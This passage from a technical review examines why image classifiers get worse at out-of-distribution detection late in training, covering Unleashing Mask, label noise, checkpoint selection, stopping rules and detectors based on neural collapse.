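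| WideResNet-40-4, CIFAR-100 (500, 800 or 1,000 images) | 89.6% / 86.5% | 85.6% / 79.7% | 86.9% / 80.0% |

Tuning on atypical images gave the worse FPR95 in all twelve comparisons, by half a point to 14 points and about 4.5 points on average. It also gave the worse AUROC in eleven comparisons and tied in the twelfth. This is the best evidence for the account because the experimenters chose what the network learned instead of only observing it.

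The size of the weight change confounds this comparison, though. The network fits atypical images badly, which gives them much larger gradients, so tuning on them moves the weights much further. Detection could be worse afterward because the network changed more, regardless of what it learned. A fairer comparison would match the size of the weight change.

The results also lack a figure for the epoch-60 network before tuning, so they don't show whether typical images helped, did nothing or did less harm than atypical ones. But tuning on a few hundred images seems to harm detection even when they are typical. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 had an AUROC of 82.9% to 85.9% after tuning on typical images. The fully trained network, which had fitted the atypical images too, reached at least 87.1% on every OOD dataset with the softmax, ODIN and energy scores.

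A more direct test would be to continue training from epoch 60 on all the training images except the atypical ones, with the original learning-rate schedule. A second run would instead leave out the same number of typical images. If memorizing atypical examples causes the decline, FPR95 should stay low in the first run and rise in the second.

### Forgetting with a target loss

Zhu and colleagues also tried to reverse the decline. Their method, Unleashing Mask (UM), starts from a finished network and tunes it until its training loss has risen to a chosen target. To set the target, they make a copy of the network and delete a small random share of the weights in each layer. Atypical images should suffer most, because their classification depends on details that are easy to disturb. The copy's average loss on training images becomes the target $t$, which stays fixed. The tuning then minimizes

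$$L_{\text{UM}} = |\ell - t| + t$$

where $\ell$ is the network's current cross-entropy loss. Above the target, this is ordinary training. Below it, a higher loss gives a lower $L_{\text{UM}}$, so the update reverses direction and pushes the loss up.

For example, with a target of 0.10 and a batch of five images, the network could give the correct label a probability of 0.99 for four images and 0.70 for the fifth.

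1. The losses are 0.010 for each of the four and 0.357 for the fifth, so the average loss is 0.079 and $L_{\text{UM}}$ is 0.021 + 0.10 = 0.121.
2. The average is below the target, so the update raises the loss.
3. The gradient with respect to the correct label's logit has a magnitude of 0.01 for each of the four and 0.30 for the fifth. The update therefore tends to affect the fifth image most.
4. Suppose the fifth image's probability drops to 0.60 and the others stay the same. The average loss is now 0.110, and so is $L_{\text{UM}}$. The loss is above the target, so the next update lowers it again.

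Over many batches, the loss settles around the target. The target was 0.10 for CIFAR-10, 1.20 for CIFAR-100 and 0.6 for ImageNet.

The paper's text and printed algorithm are inconsistent about how many weights are deleted. With the 97.5% mask ratio given for CIFAR-10, the copy keeps 97.5% of its weights according to the text, but only 2.5% according to the algorithm. The text is almost certainly right. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, and a network left with a random 2.5% of its weights would be very unlikely to get as low as 0.10.

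The method never identifies the atypical images, and it can reach its target loss without forgetting them. In a batch of 256, the average loss is 0.10 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.055 for eight images and 0.99 for the rest. The average is also 0.10 if that probability is 0.905 for every image, in which case the network classifies them all correctly. The larger gradients of badly fitted images make the first outcome more likely but don't guarantee it. The unusual images that Zhu and colleagues display were misclassified by the masked copy, so they don't show what the tuned network has forgotten.

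UM lowers accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues also propose a pruning variant, UMAP. It leaves the weights unchanged but gives each one a score and switches off the lowest-scoring weights in each layer. Training adjusts the scores until the pruned network's loss reaches the same target. Detection uses the pruned network and classification uses the original, which preserves full accuracy but requires running each image through both.

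When Zhu and colleagues pruned the network in the same way but used the ordinary loss, which fell towards zero, it was no better at detection than the original network. The improvement therefore came from the target loss, although this control can't show whether the higher loss works by removing atypical examples or by lowering confidence in general.

### Does forgetting restore detection?

These are the results with the energy score, averaged over seven OOD datasets. Each cell gives the original network, then UM, then UMAP:

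| Network and training data | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 42.7% / 33.3% / 30.7% | 92.1% / 93.7% / 94.0% | 94.0% / 92.8% / 94.0% |
| WideResNet-40-4, CIFAR-10 | 58.5% / 40.4% / 50.2% | 87.7% / 91.7% / 88.8% | 93.9% / 92.7% / 93.9% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 78.5% / 74.1% / 72.2% | 76.3% / 76.2% / 75.6% | 74.9% / 64.6% / 74.9% |
| WideResNet-40-4, CIFAR-100 | 81.4% / 74.3% / 68.2% | 74.0% / 76.1% / 77.4% | 75.0% / 59.1% / 75.0% |

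On CIFAR-10, UM lowered FPR95 by 9 points for one network and 18 for the other, while reducing accuracy by little more than one point. It also lowered FPR95 from 57.5% to 47.3% for a ResNet-50 that others had trained on ImageNet. These results are consistent with late training having hidden an ability that the network still had.

The results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 fit the memorization account less well. For DenseNet-101, UM improved FPR95 by 4 points but left AUROC unchanged, and accuracy fell by 10 points. Much of the drop in accuracy is explained by the target average loss of 1.20, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.30 for the correct label ($e^{-1.2}$). To reach that loss, the network must forget far more than a few atypical examples.

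Results on near OOD data are harder to reconcile with this account. When DenseNet-101 was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, UM barely changed FPR95 (54.65% to 54.62%) and made AUROC slightly worse. With the datasets swapped, FPR95 rose from 82.2% to 89.6% and AUROC fell from 75.3% to 66.1%. WideResNet-40-4 lost almost 14 points of AUROC on the same pair. If atypical examples stretch each class's region outwards, near OOD images should be among the first it takes in, and forgetting those examples should improve near OOD detection. A possible explanation is that forgetting also removes the fine distinctions that near OOD detection needs.

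The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison. Zhu and colleagues chose the target using OOD images, from TinyImageNet for the CIFAR networks and SVHN for the ImageNet network. The plain energy score had no such tuning. With ASH, a stronger detector that removes and rescales some of the network's activations before computing the energy score, UM lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 only from 25.9% to 23.9%. ASH on the ordinary network was better than the energy score after UM. A stronger detector may therefore recover some of what UM restores without making the finished network forget anything.

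Fitting the training classes less well is not enough to improve detection. On DenseNet-101, strong weight decay cut accuracy to 88.5% and strong dropout cut it to 75.3%. Both lowered accuracy more than UM did, yet they made FPR95 worse while UM improved it.

Most of the ordinary remedies helped on WideResNet-40-4, and moderate weight decay was the best of them. Its FPR95 matched UMAP's but was 10 points worse than UM's. This comparison does not measure how much each method reduced memorization.

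### What the theorem proves

Zhu and colleagues support their account with a theorem adapted from *POEM* (2022), a paper by Ming, Fan and Li on choosing outliers to train on. The theorem assumes that feature vectors of ID inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$, that those of outliers follow one with mean $-\mu$, and that both have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear detector with weights $\theta$ accepts an input with feature vector $x$ as ID when $\theta^\top x > 0$.

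For an outlier, $\theta^\top x$ has a normal distribution with mean $-\mu^\top\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$. The false positive rate (FPR), the probability that the detector accepts an outlier, is therefore

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top \theta}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right), \qquad Q(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_x^{\infty} e^{-t^2/2}\, dt$$

The theorem gives a lower bound for the ratio inside $Q$, which holds with high probability:

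$$\frac{\mu^\top \theta}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \sigma^{1/2}\lVert\mu\rVert^{3/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\left(|\alpha-\delta^*| + \epsilon\right)}{2\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of examples and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The important term is $|\alpha-\delta^*|$, which represents the gap between the real outliers and a set of imaginary ones from which the network is supposed to have learned to detect outliers. As the gap shrinks, the lower bound rises, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the upper bound on the false positive rate falls.

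This last step requires a decreasing function. The paper writes it as "erf" without defining it, but the standard error function increases from 0.84 at 1 to 0.995 at 2, which would reverse the conclusion. *POEM* uses the same name but defines it as the upper tail of the normal distribution, which is the $Q$ above. $Q$ falls from 0.16 at 1 to 0.02 at 2, so the direction is right under that definition. The proof's steps also give an extra factor of $\sigma$ in the denominator that both papers omit, which changes the size of the bound but not its direction.

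The theorem's assumptions are a greater weakness. Zhu and colleagues assume that the imaginary outliers exist and that UM brings them closer to the real ones. Their model treats all ID data as one group without classes and has no training epochs or atypical examples, so nothing in it can be memorized. The theorem implies a better bound if forgetting narrows the gap, but it doesn't show whether memorization widened the gap in the first place, which is the question it was supposed to help answer.

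### Networks that learn wrong labels

A network can fit randomly replaced labels only by memorizing them one at a time, because no pattern connects them to the images. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied how wrong training labels affect OOD detection. They trained three kinds of network on 22 versions of their datasets, with three random seeds each, and saved an early and a last checkpoint, which gave 396 classifiers. They applied 20 detectors to each classifier and took the median AUROC over seven OOD datasets.

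The noisy CIFAR-10 labels came from human annotators who had made real mistakes. A majority vote among three annotators was wrong for 9% of the images, and choosing the worst of the three labels raised this to 40%. Each of these label sets also had a version with the same share of random errors. Even at 9% noise, the median AUROC over all models dropped by more than 5 points.

The table shows the best AUROC that four detectors reached with any combination of network, seed and checkpoint:

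| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong, human | 9% wrong, random | 40% wrong, human | 40% wrong, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Energy score | 91.3% | 84.9% | 81.6% | 83.0% | 77.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.6% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The experimenters changed the labels, so the drop is a causal effect of wrong labels. This doesn't establish that memorizing them causes the drop, because wrong labels also make the network a worse classifier. The two head-side detectors did worse with random mistakes than with human ones, as we would expect if memorization were the cause, since human mistakes often follow patterns that a network can learn rather than memorize. But the Mahalanobis score did better with random mistakes. Each result is the best case out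 of 18 models, so small differences between results may be due to chance.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trace much of the damage to accuracy. Because AUROC is an average over ID inputs, it splits exactly into a part for the inputs that the network classifies correctly and a part for those it gets wrong:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

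Here $a$ is the accuracy. For the maximum softmax probability, they found that the second part was typically about 0.5, so this detector couldn't separate the network's own mistakes from OOD inputs. If the first part stays at 0.95 and the second at 0.5, reducing accuracy from 95% to 80% lowers AUROC from 0.93 to 0.86.

This mechanism can't explain the decline that Zhu and colleagues found. They used the dataset's standard labels, and accuracy was rising, which by itself would have improved AUROC. They also saw the network become more confident on OOD images late in training, whereas Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that random label noise left the network less confident on all ID images. Either change makes ID and OOD scores overlap.

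The early checkpoints also give only ambiguous support to the memorization account. Almost all detectors worked better at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on cleanly labelled validation images than at the last one. This fits the account, because networks trained with noisy labels usually memorize most of the wrong ones late in training. But the early checkpoint was chosen for its accuracy, so its advantage could come from misclassifying fewer ID images. Early stopping also didn't make detectors more robust in every respect, since detection sometimes fell more at the early checkpoint than at the last one for the same loss of accuracy due to label noise.

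### Evidence since 2024

No independent repetition of the tuning experiment or of UM's results seems to have appeared by October 2026, but later studies address related questions. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (Al Azad and Ibrahim, 2025) found that combining existing methods for noisy labels with existing OOD detectors was not enough to solve the problem. This could mean that memorization is only part of the cause, but it could also be the main cause, because methods for noisy labels usually reduce the memorization of wrong labels without preventing it completely. The paper's own method, which corrects the loss for label errors and separates the data into a simple structure and sparse deviations, outperformed earlier detectors, most clearly under severe noise.

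*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Across 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets, detection at first improved with accuracy, but then declined among the networks whose advanced training recipes had raised accuracy above the baseline. This weakens the argument that accuracy and detection conflict only within a training run and improve together across networks. It is also much broader evidence that a better classifier can be a worse detector. But a training recipe can change the data augmentation, the loss and the length of training all at once, so a difference between recipes doesn't show whether memorization caused the decline.

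## Can a good checkpoint be picked without out-of-distribution data?

Whatever causes detection to decline late in training, an earlier checkpoint is useful only if the user can identify it. Researchers do this by testing every checkpoint on OOD data, which users usually don't have. Selecting a checkpoint this way also overstates the gain, because the best test result is partly due to chance.

Some rules for picking a checkpoint need no OOD data. Stopping training based on validation accuracy doesn't reliably improve detection. Averaging the weights of many checkpoints makes detection steadier but doesn't remove the decline. Two other rules try to stop training just before detection gets worse, but they were designed for a task in which the training data already contain the outliers.

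### How much do neighbouring checkpoints differ?

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked AUROC on LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs. At first, AUROC rose as the training and test errors fell. When the training error approached zero, AUROC began to fall, although the test error was still improving. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with other networks. In the final stage, the test error was stable, but AUROC swung sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. The swings also appeared on five other OOD datasets, on a WideResNet-28-10 and with other detection scores.

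When Cheng and colleagues moved the finished network's weights a small distance in ten random directions, AUROC and FPR95 changed sharply. Accuracy can be much steadier because it depends only on which logit is largest, while a detector's scores also depend on how large the logits or features are. A small change in the weights can therefore shift many scores without changing any predicted class.

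Cheng and colleagues show these swings only as curves. *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard deviation of AUROC over the last 15 epochs for five detectors, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The detectors are the Mahalanobis score, ODIN, GradNorm, ViM and the paper's own method, also called GROOD. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the final layer, and ViM combines logits and features. GROOD places an artificial OOD point in feature space and measures how strongly each input would pull on it.

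| Detector | Standard deviation, far OOD | Expected gain from luck, far OOD | Standard deviation, near OOD | Expected gain from luck, near OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 1.05 | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| ViM | 0.95 | 1.6 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| GradNorm | 0.62 | 1.1 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| ODIN | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| GROOD | 0.38 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

All values are in AUROC points. The standard deviations come from ElAraby and colleagues, and the gains come from the calculation below. An unlucky checkpoint hurts performance less with ODIN or GROOD than with the Mahalanobis score. But a steady detector isn't necessarily a good one, since GROOD reached an AUROC of 78.9% on near OOD data for CIFAR-100, below the 80.3% of the maximum softmax probability.

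### How much can luck add?

Suppose that AUROC has no trend over the last $n$ epochs and that each checkpoint's value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The last checkpoint is then an ordinary draw and lies at the mean on average. The best checkpoint is the largest of $n$ draws, and its expected distance above the mean is

$$\sigma \cdot n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

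where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For 15 draws this comes to $1.736\,\sigma$. With the Mahalanobis score's $\sigma$ of 1.05 points on far OOD data, the best checkpoint would beat the last by 1.8 points on average, although no epoch is systematically better than another.

A checkpoint that detects house numbers unusually well by luck will do so again on the same images, because its weights are fixed. But the advantage may not carry over to other OOD data or to the same epoch of a new run, so a user who expects unknown inputs can't count on it.

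The expected gain of 1.8 points is probably too high, because each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before and so is not independent of it. ElAraby and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a cosine schedule from a learning rate of 0.1. The rate had fallen to about 0.005 by epoch 85 and 0.0006 by epoch 95, so the last few checkpoints must have been nearly identical. If the 15 checkpoints behaved like five independent ones, the factor would drop from 1.736 to 1.163 and the expected gain to about 1.2 points.

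A trend may also contribute to the standard deviation. If AUROC fell steadily by 3.4 points over the 15 epochs, its standard deviation would also be 1.05. The best checkpoint would then be the first of the 15, and its advantage would be a real effect of stopping earlier. The standard deviation alone can't distinguish a trend from random fluctuation, so a study needs to show the curve or repeat the run.

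Zhu and colleagues only plot the gap between their best and last checkpoints, so the closest reported gains for comparison are Unleashing Mask's improvements in AUROC with the energy score on CIFAR-10, which are 1.7 points for DenseNet-101 and 4 points for WideResNet-40-4. The smaller gain is about what luck could add for the Mahalanobis score on far OOD data, but more than twice the 0.7 points luck could add for ODIN. ODIN is the better comparison because it and the energy score both use the logits. The comparison is still rough, since the networks and training data differ and Unleashing Mask doesn't pick the best of 15 checkpoints.

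Gaining one or two AUROC points by picking the best late checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that stopping early helps. Researchers could remove most of the bias by choosing the epoch on some runs and OOD datasets and testing it on new runs and different OOD data.

### Stopping by validation accuracy

The simplest rule that needs no OOD data is to keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out ID images. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, this rule raised the energy score's AUROC on WideResNet-40-4 by 0.38 points but worsened its FPR95 by 9 points. The ordinary network's standard deviation between runs was 0.54 points for AUROC and 1.94 points for FPR95. The AUROC improvement could therefore easily be chance. The change in FPR95 is harder to dismiss, although the early-stopped network's result has no reported standard deviation.

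The effect of early stopping on ODIN for the same network is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues report two results for ordinary training. Both have an accuracy of 93.86%, but one has an FPR95 of 60.1% and the other 65.7%. The early-stopped network had an FPR95 of 65.1%, so the rule either raised FPR95 by 5 points or lowered it by 0.6, depending on which result is the baseline.

Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint because it hardly changes late in training. The early-stopped WideResNet-40-4 was 0.13 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one, or 13 images in a test set of 10,000. For DenseNet-101 the difference was 2 images. With differences this small, the most accurate checkpoint may come from almost any late epoch, and detection can vary a lot between those epochs. Validation loss would not have helped either, because it kept falling. The label-noise experiments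 of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed that accuracy is more useful when many training labels are wrong.

### Averaging the weights

Instead of choosing one late checkpoint, a user can average the weights of many. Cheng and colleagues update the average after each new set of weights:

$$\bar\theta_n = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar\theta_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,\theta_n$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the $n$-th set of weights since averaging began. If one weight takes the values 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9, its average goes from 0.9 to 1.05 and then to 1.0. Cheng and colleagues call this an exponential moving average, which would give recent checkpoints more influence, but their formula counts every checkpoint equally. They began averaging at epoch 100 of 200. Training continues unchanged alongside the averaging, so the method adds almost no computation.

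Averaging the weights of several checkpoints helps if they fluctuate around a centre where the network detects out-of-distribution data well. The fluctuations partly cancel, so the averaged network is closer to the centre than most single checkpoints. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the averaged network's AUROC changed much less from epoch to epoch, and small random changes to its weights did less harm.

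Some of this steadiness comes from the averaging itself. After 50 checkpoints, a new checkpoint moves the average only about a fiftieth of the way toward it, so the curve would be smooth even if the averaged network were a poor detector. Averaging also didn't prevent the decline that begins when the training error approaches zero. If detection peaks before averaging starts, every checkpoint in the average comes from after the peak.

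Cheng and colleagues therefore combined averaging with pruning, which removes the smallest weights. They trained the network, removed a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training and trained again, nine times in all. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with the maximum softmax probability:

| Network | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, pruned | AUROC, pruned and averaged | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, pruned | FPR95, pruned and averaged |
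|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.6% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 91.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% | 46.2% | 41.6% | 37.2% |

Most of the improvement in AUROC came from pruning, which requires training the network many times. Averaging added only 0.4 and 0.6 points. No network in the comparison used averaging alone, so the results don't show how much averaging, which takes less compute, would help without pruning. The main reason to average is to avoid depending on one late checkpoint.

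### Stopping rules for contaminated training data

Two rules do look for the point in training when detection starts to get worse. Both are for unsupervised outlier detection, where an unlabeled dataset contains a few outliers among mostly normal records, or inliers. The model trains on the whole dataset and then has to find the outliers in it. A common choice of model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and reconstructs it. Its reconstruction error is both the training loss and the outlier score.

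An autoencoder usually fits the inliers first, because they are numerous and their gradients point in similar directions. The outliers keep a high loss for a while, which distinguishes them from the inliers. If training continues, the model learns to reconstruct the outliers too, and detection gets worse while the loss keeps improving.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EntropyStop*, try to stop before that happens. The rule had already appeared in a preprint, *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023). It divides each record's loss by the sum of all losses, which gives shares $u_i$ that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

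$$H = -\sum_i u_i \log u_i$$

The entropy is high when all records have similar losses and low when a few records account for most of the total. Take four inliers and one outlier:

1. At the start, all five losses are 1. Each share is 0.2, and the entropy is 1.61.
2. The model fits the inliers. Their losses drop to 0.1 each and the outlier's to 0.6, so the outlier has 60% of the total. The entropy is 1.23.
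3. The model starts to fit the outlier. Its loss drops to 0.1 and the inliers' to 0.05 each. The outlier's share is now only a third, and the entropy is back up to 1.56.

The rule keeps the weights from the second step, where the entropy is lowest. To avoid reacting to noise, it accepts a new minimum only if the entropy fell to it fairly smoothly. Training stops after a set number of iterations without a new minimum.

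Huang and colleagues tested the rule on 47 datasets of tabular records. It raised the autoencoder's average AUROC from 0.741 to 0.768 and needed less than 8% of the usual training time on average. But entropy and AUROC were strongly negatively correlated on only slightly more than half of the datasets. On the others the correlation was weak or even positive, for example where the model scored many records labeled normal as unusual.

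They also compared the chosen iteration with the best one, which they could identify only by using the labels. For RDP, a model that learns to predict random distances between records, AUROC was 0.735 at the last iteration, 0.754 at the chosen one and 0.798 at the best one. The rule captured less than a third of the apparent gain. The true gain is probably smaller, since the best score among some 300 iterations is partly due to chance.

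Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GradStop*, replaced the losses with gradients. After each epoch, the rule computes a gradient for every record in a sample. It then forms one group from the records with the largest gradients, which are more likely to be outliers, and another from those with the smallest. For each group $G$ it measures how well the gradients agree:

$$C(G) = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{i} g_i \right\rVert}{\sum_{i} \lVert g_i \rVert}$$

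This cohesion is 1 if all gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel. As long as the likely inliers' gradients agree much more than the likely outliers' do, the model is probably still learning what the inliers have in common. Training stops when the difference is small and hasn't grown for a set number of epochs. If the angle between the two groups' summed gradients is large at the start, the rule keeps the untrained model, on the assumption that training would only make detection worse.

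Across the same 47 datasets, GradStop raised the autoencoder's AUROC from 0.758 to 0.775, compared with 0.769 for EntropyStop. For a variational autoencoder, AUROC rose only from 0.746 to 0.747. GradStop's largest gain was for DeepSVDD, a model that maps records close to a central point and flags those that land far from it. AUROC rose from 0.502, about chance, to 0.648, while EntropyStop reached only 0.51. But Huang and colleagues reported 0.637 for DeepSVDD without a stopping rule and 0.679 with EntropyStop, so GradStop's advantage depends heavily on how the model was set up.

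### What carries over to classifiers?

Neither rule transfers directly to a classifier. Both rules work because outliers in the training data affect the losses and gradients, and a classifier's training set normally contains no OOD inputs. When Huang and colleagues removed the outliers from two datasets, the autoencoder's AUROC rose steadily and then levelled off, so there was no decline for a rule to detect. Classifiers can get worse at detection even without OOD inputs in their training data, so at least part of their decline must have a different cause.

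Autoencoders also differ from classifiers in that their loss is also their outlier score. A classifier's cross-entropy loss depends on the correct label, which an OOD input doesn't have, and detectors such as the energy score rank inputs differently from the loss. The argument that links low entropy to good outlier detection therefore doesn't apply to classifiers.

The order of learning might carry over. Classifiers also tend to fit typical examples first, so loss entropy or gradient cohesion could show when a network starts fitting the atypical ones. If memorizing those examples causes the decline in detection, that would be a good time to stop training. Researchers could test this on saved checkpoints by computing the entropy from the training losses and checking whether its minimum falls near the best epoch for detection. They would need OOD data to evaluate the rule, but users could apply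 it without any. Unleashing Mask isn't yet free of OOD data, because Zhu and colleagues used OOD images to choose its target loss.

NC1 could also be used to pick a checkpoint, since it requires only the training data, although none of the rules above uses it. But collapse usually keeps getting stronger in the terminal phase, so NC1 has no minimum that would mark a good place to stop. A rule based on NC1 would need a threshold, and a value that suits ten classes may not suit a hundred. The right threshold would also depend on whether stronger collapse helps or harms the detector in use.

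## Why might collapse help or harm a detector?

Neural collapse shrinks each training class in feature space, which could help or harm OOD detection. Tighter classes make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect if those inputs keep landing between the classes, and several detectors rely on this effect. But if the network also pulls unfamiliar inputs onto the class means, they become harder to detect, as studies of narrow training sets describe.

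### Room between tight classes

A detector might accept an input when its features lie within a certain distance of a class mean. With ten classes, the centred means span nine dimensions. If collapse halves the radius of each class, the detector can halve that distance, and the volume it accepts in those nine dimensions becomes 2⁹ = 512 times smaller.

This only helps if the features of OOD inputs don't also shrink towards the class means. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) found some evidence that they don't. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and computed NC1 separately for the familiar and OOD datasets. NC1 fell towards zero on familiar data, but on OOD data it grew or settled at a higher value. Since NC1 is a ratio, a high value may only mean that the OOD classes lie close together, and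 it doesn't show where they lie.

### The share of a feature inside the class subspace

To find out where OOD features lie, Ben Ammar and colleagues measured the angle between the mean OOD feature and each class mean:

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{|\langle \mu_c, \mu_{\text{OOD}}\rangle|}{\lVert\mu_c\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\text{OOD}}\rVert}$$

A deviation of zero means that the OOD mean is perpendicular to every class mean. The ViT and the ResNet-18 were both trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the OOD data. The deviation decreased during training and ended lower for the ViT. The paper proposes this growing orthogonality as a fifth property of neural collapse, NC5.

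Their detector, also called NECO, follows from NC1 and NC5:

1. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the training features vary most. Let $P$ be the projection onto the first $d$ of them.
2. If NC1 holds exactly, every training feature equals its class mean. The features then vary only along differences between class means, and with $d$ at most $C-1$, all the chosen directions lie in the space that these differences span.
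3. An OOD mean that is perpendicular to every class mean is also perpendicular to every difference between them, so its projection is zero.
4. A familiar feature usually keeps much of its length under the projection. Dividing by its full length gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\lVert P\,h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

A feature with length 4 inside the subspace and 3 outside it scores 0.8. One with length 1 inside and 3 outside scores 0.32.

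The paper's own proof relies on the false lemma that projection keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both become (1, 0) when projected onto the first axis. The conclusion about the OOD mean still follows from the steps above, which don't use the lemma.

A more serious limitation is that the result concerns only the mean of the OOD features. If the class means lie along the first axis, the OOD features (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have a mean of (0, 1), which is perpendicular to that axis, yet each scores 0.95. ResNet-18 features can't be negative, which rules out this kind of cancellation, but ViT features can be negative.

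In practice, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the geometric score by the largest logit. On a ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet, the geometric score alone had an average AUROC of 91.5%, the largest logit alone 93.0% and their product 94.1%. The geometric score is therefore weaker than the logit, but it adds information when the two are combined.

They also chose the $d$ with the lowest FPR95 separately for each OOD dataset. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best values were 130 for CIFAR-100 and 250 for SVHN. Ten class means differ along only nine directions, so the detector was using many directions beyond the simplex. Detection changed little once $d$ was large enough. When no OOD data are available, the paper suggests keeping enough directions to explain 90% of the variance.

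The benefit also depended on the OOD data. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO reached an AUROC of 88.6% on SVHN, compared with 77.3% for the maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-10, a near-OOD dataset, NECO reached only 70.3%, compared with 75.4% for the maximum softmax probability.

### Alignment with the classifier's weights

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, used the head's weights as well as the features. Under NC1 and NC3 together, a centred training feature approaches a multiple of its class's row of weights $w_c$:

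$$h(x) - \mu_G \;\to\; \lambda\, w_c, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\lVert \mu_c-\mu_G\rVert}{\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

A familiar input's centred feature should therefore point in nearly the same direction as the weights of its predicted class. The detector, called NCI, measures this alignment and adds a term for the size of the feature:

$$s_{\text{NCI}}(x) = \frac{w_c \cdot (h(x)-\mu_G)}{\lVert h(x)-\mu_G\rVert} + \alpha \lVert h(x)\rVert_1$$

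Here $c$ is the predicted class, and $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature's absolute values. The first term is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the weights, multiplied by the length of the weights. Liu and Qin use the angle because a distance to $\lambda w_c$ would require an estimate of $\lambda$, which is imprecise if training stops before collapse is complete.

They justify the second term by arguing that familiar features must lie far from the origin to make room for a simplex. But a simplex can be any size, so shrinking every feature tenfold changes neither the angles nor NC1. The cross-entropy loss explains long features more directly, because the network can lower it by making the correct logits larger.

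The table gives average AUROCs from Liu and Qin's tests of finished networks:

| Detector | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.8% | 81.6% |
| Energy score | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| NECO | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| NCI, alignment only | 90.5% | 84.4% |
| NCI, alignment and size | 90.5% | 88.6% |

The size term added nothing on CIFAR-10 but added 4 points on ImageNet, where Liu and Qin report that the classes form weaker clusters. This fits the idea that alignment depends on collapse, although the two networks also differ in architecture and training data. NCI had the highest average across the two datasets, though it was not the best detector on either.

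Neither network had fully collapsed. In a separate CIFAR-10 run, NCI detected SVHN with an AUROC of 94.4% at epoch 50, compared with 91.3% for the softmax score. A detector based on collapse can therefore be effective before the collapse is complete. Liu and Qin chose $\alpha$ using images of random noise, so a user could choose it without real OOD data.

### The variance of the class distances

The Mahalanobis score uses only the distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also uses the variance of the squared distances to all classes. An input on a class mean is close to one class and equally far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. An input far from every class mean tends to have more even distances.

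Their theory makes two assumptions. The class means form a simplex ETF, with a distance $K$ between any two of them. Every familiar input, including a new one, has features within a radius $\epsilon$ of its class mean, and $\epsilon$ is less than $K/2$. Under exact collapse, one squared Euclidean distance is zero and the other $C-1$ are $K^2$, so their variance across classes is $v = K^4(C-1)/C^2$. When the features may stray from their class means by up to $\epsilon$, the theory keeps the variance within these limits:

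$$v\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{R}\right)^2 \;\le\; \text{variance} \;\le\; v\left[\left(1+\frac{\epsilon}{R}\right)^2 + (C-2)\,\frac{\epsilon^2}{R^2}\right]$$

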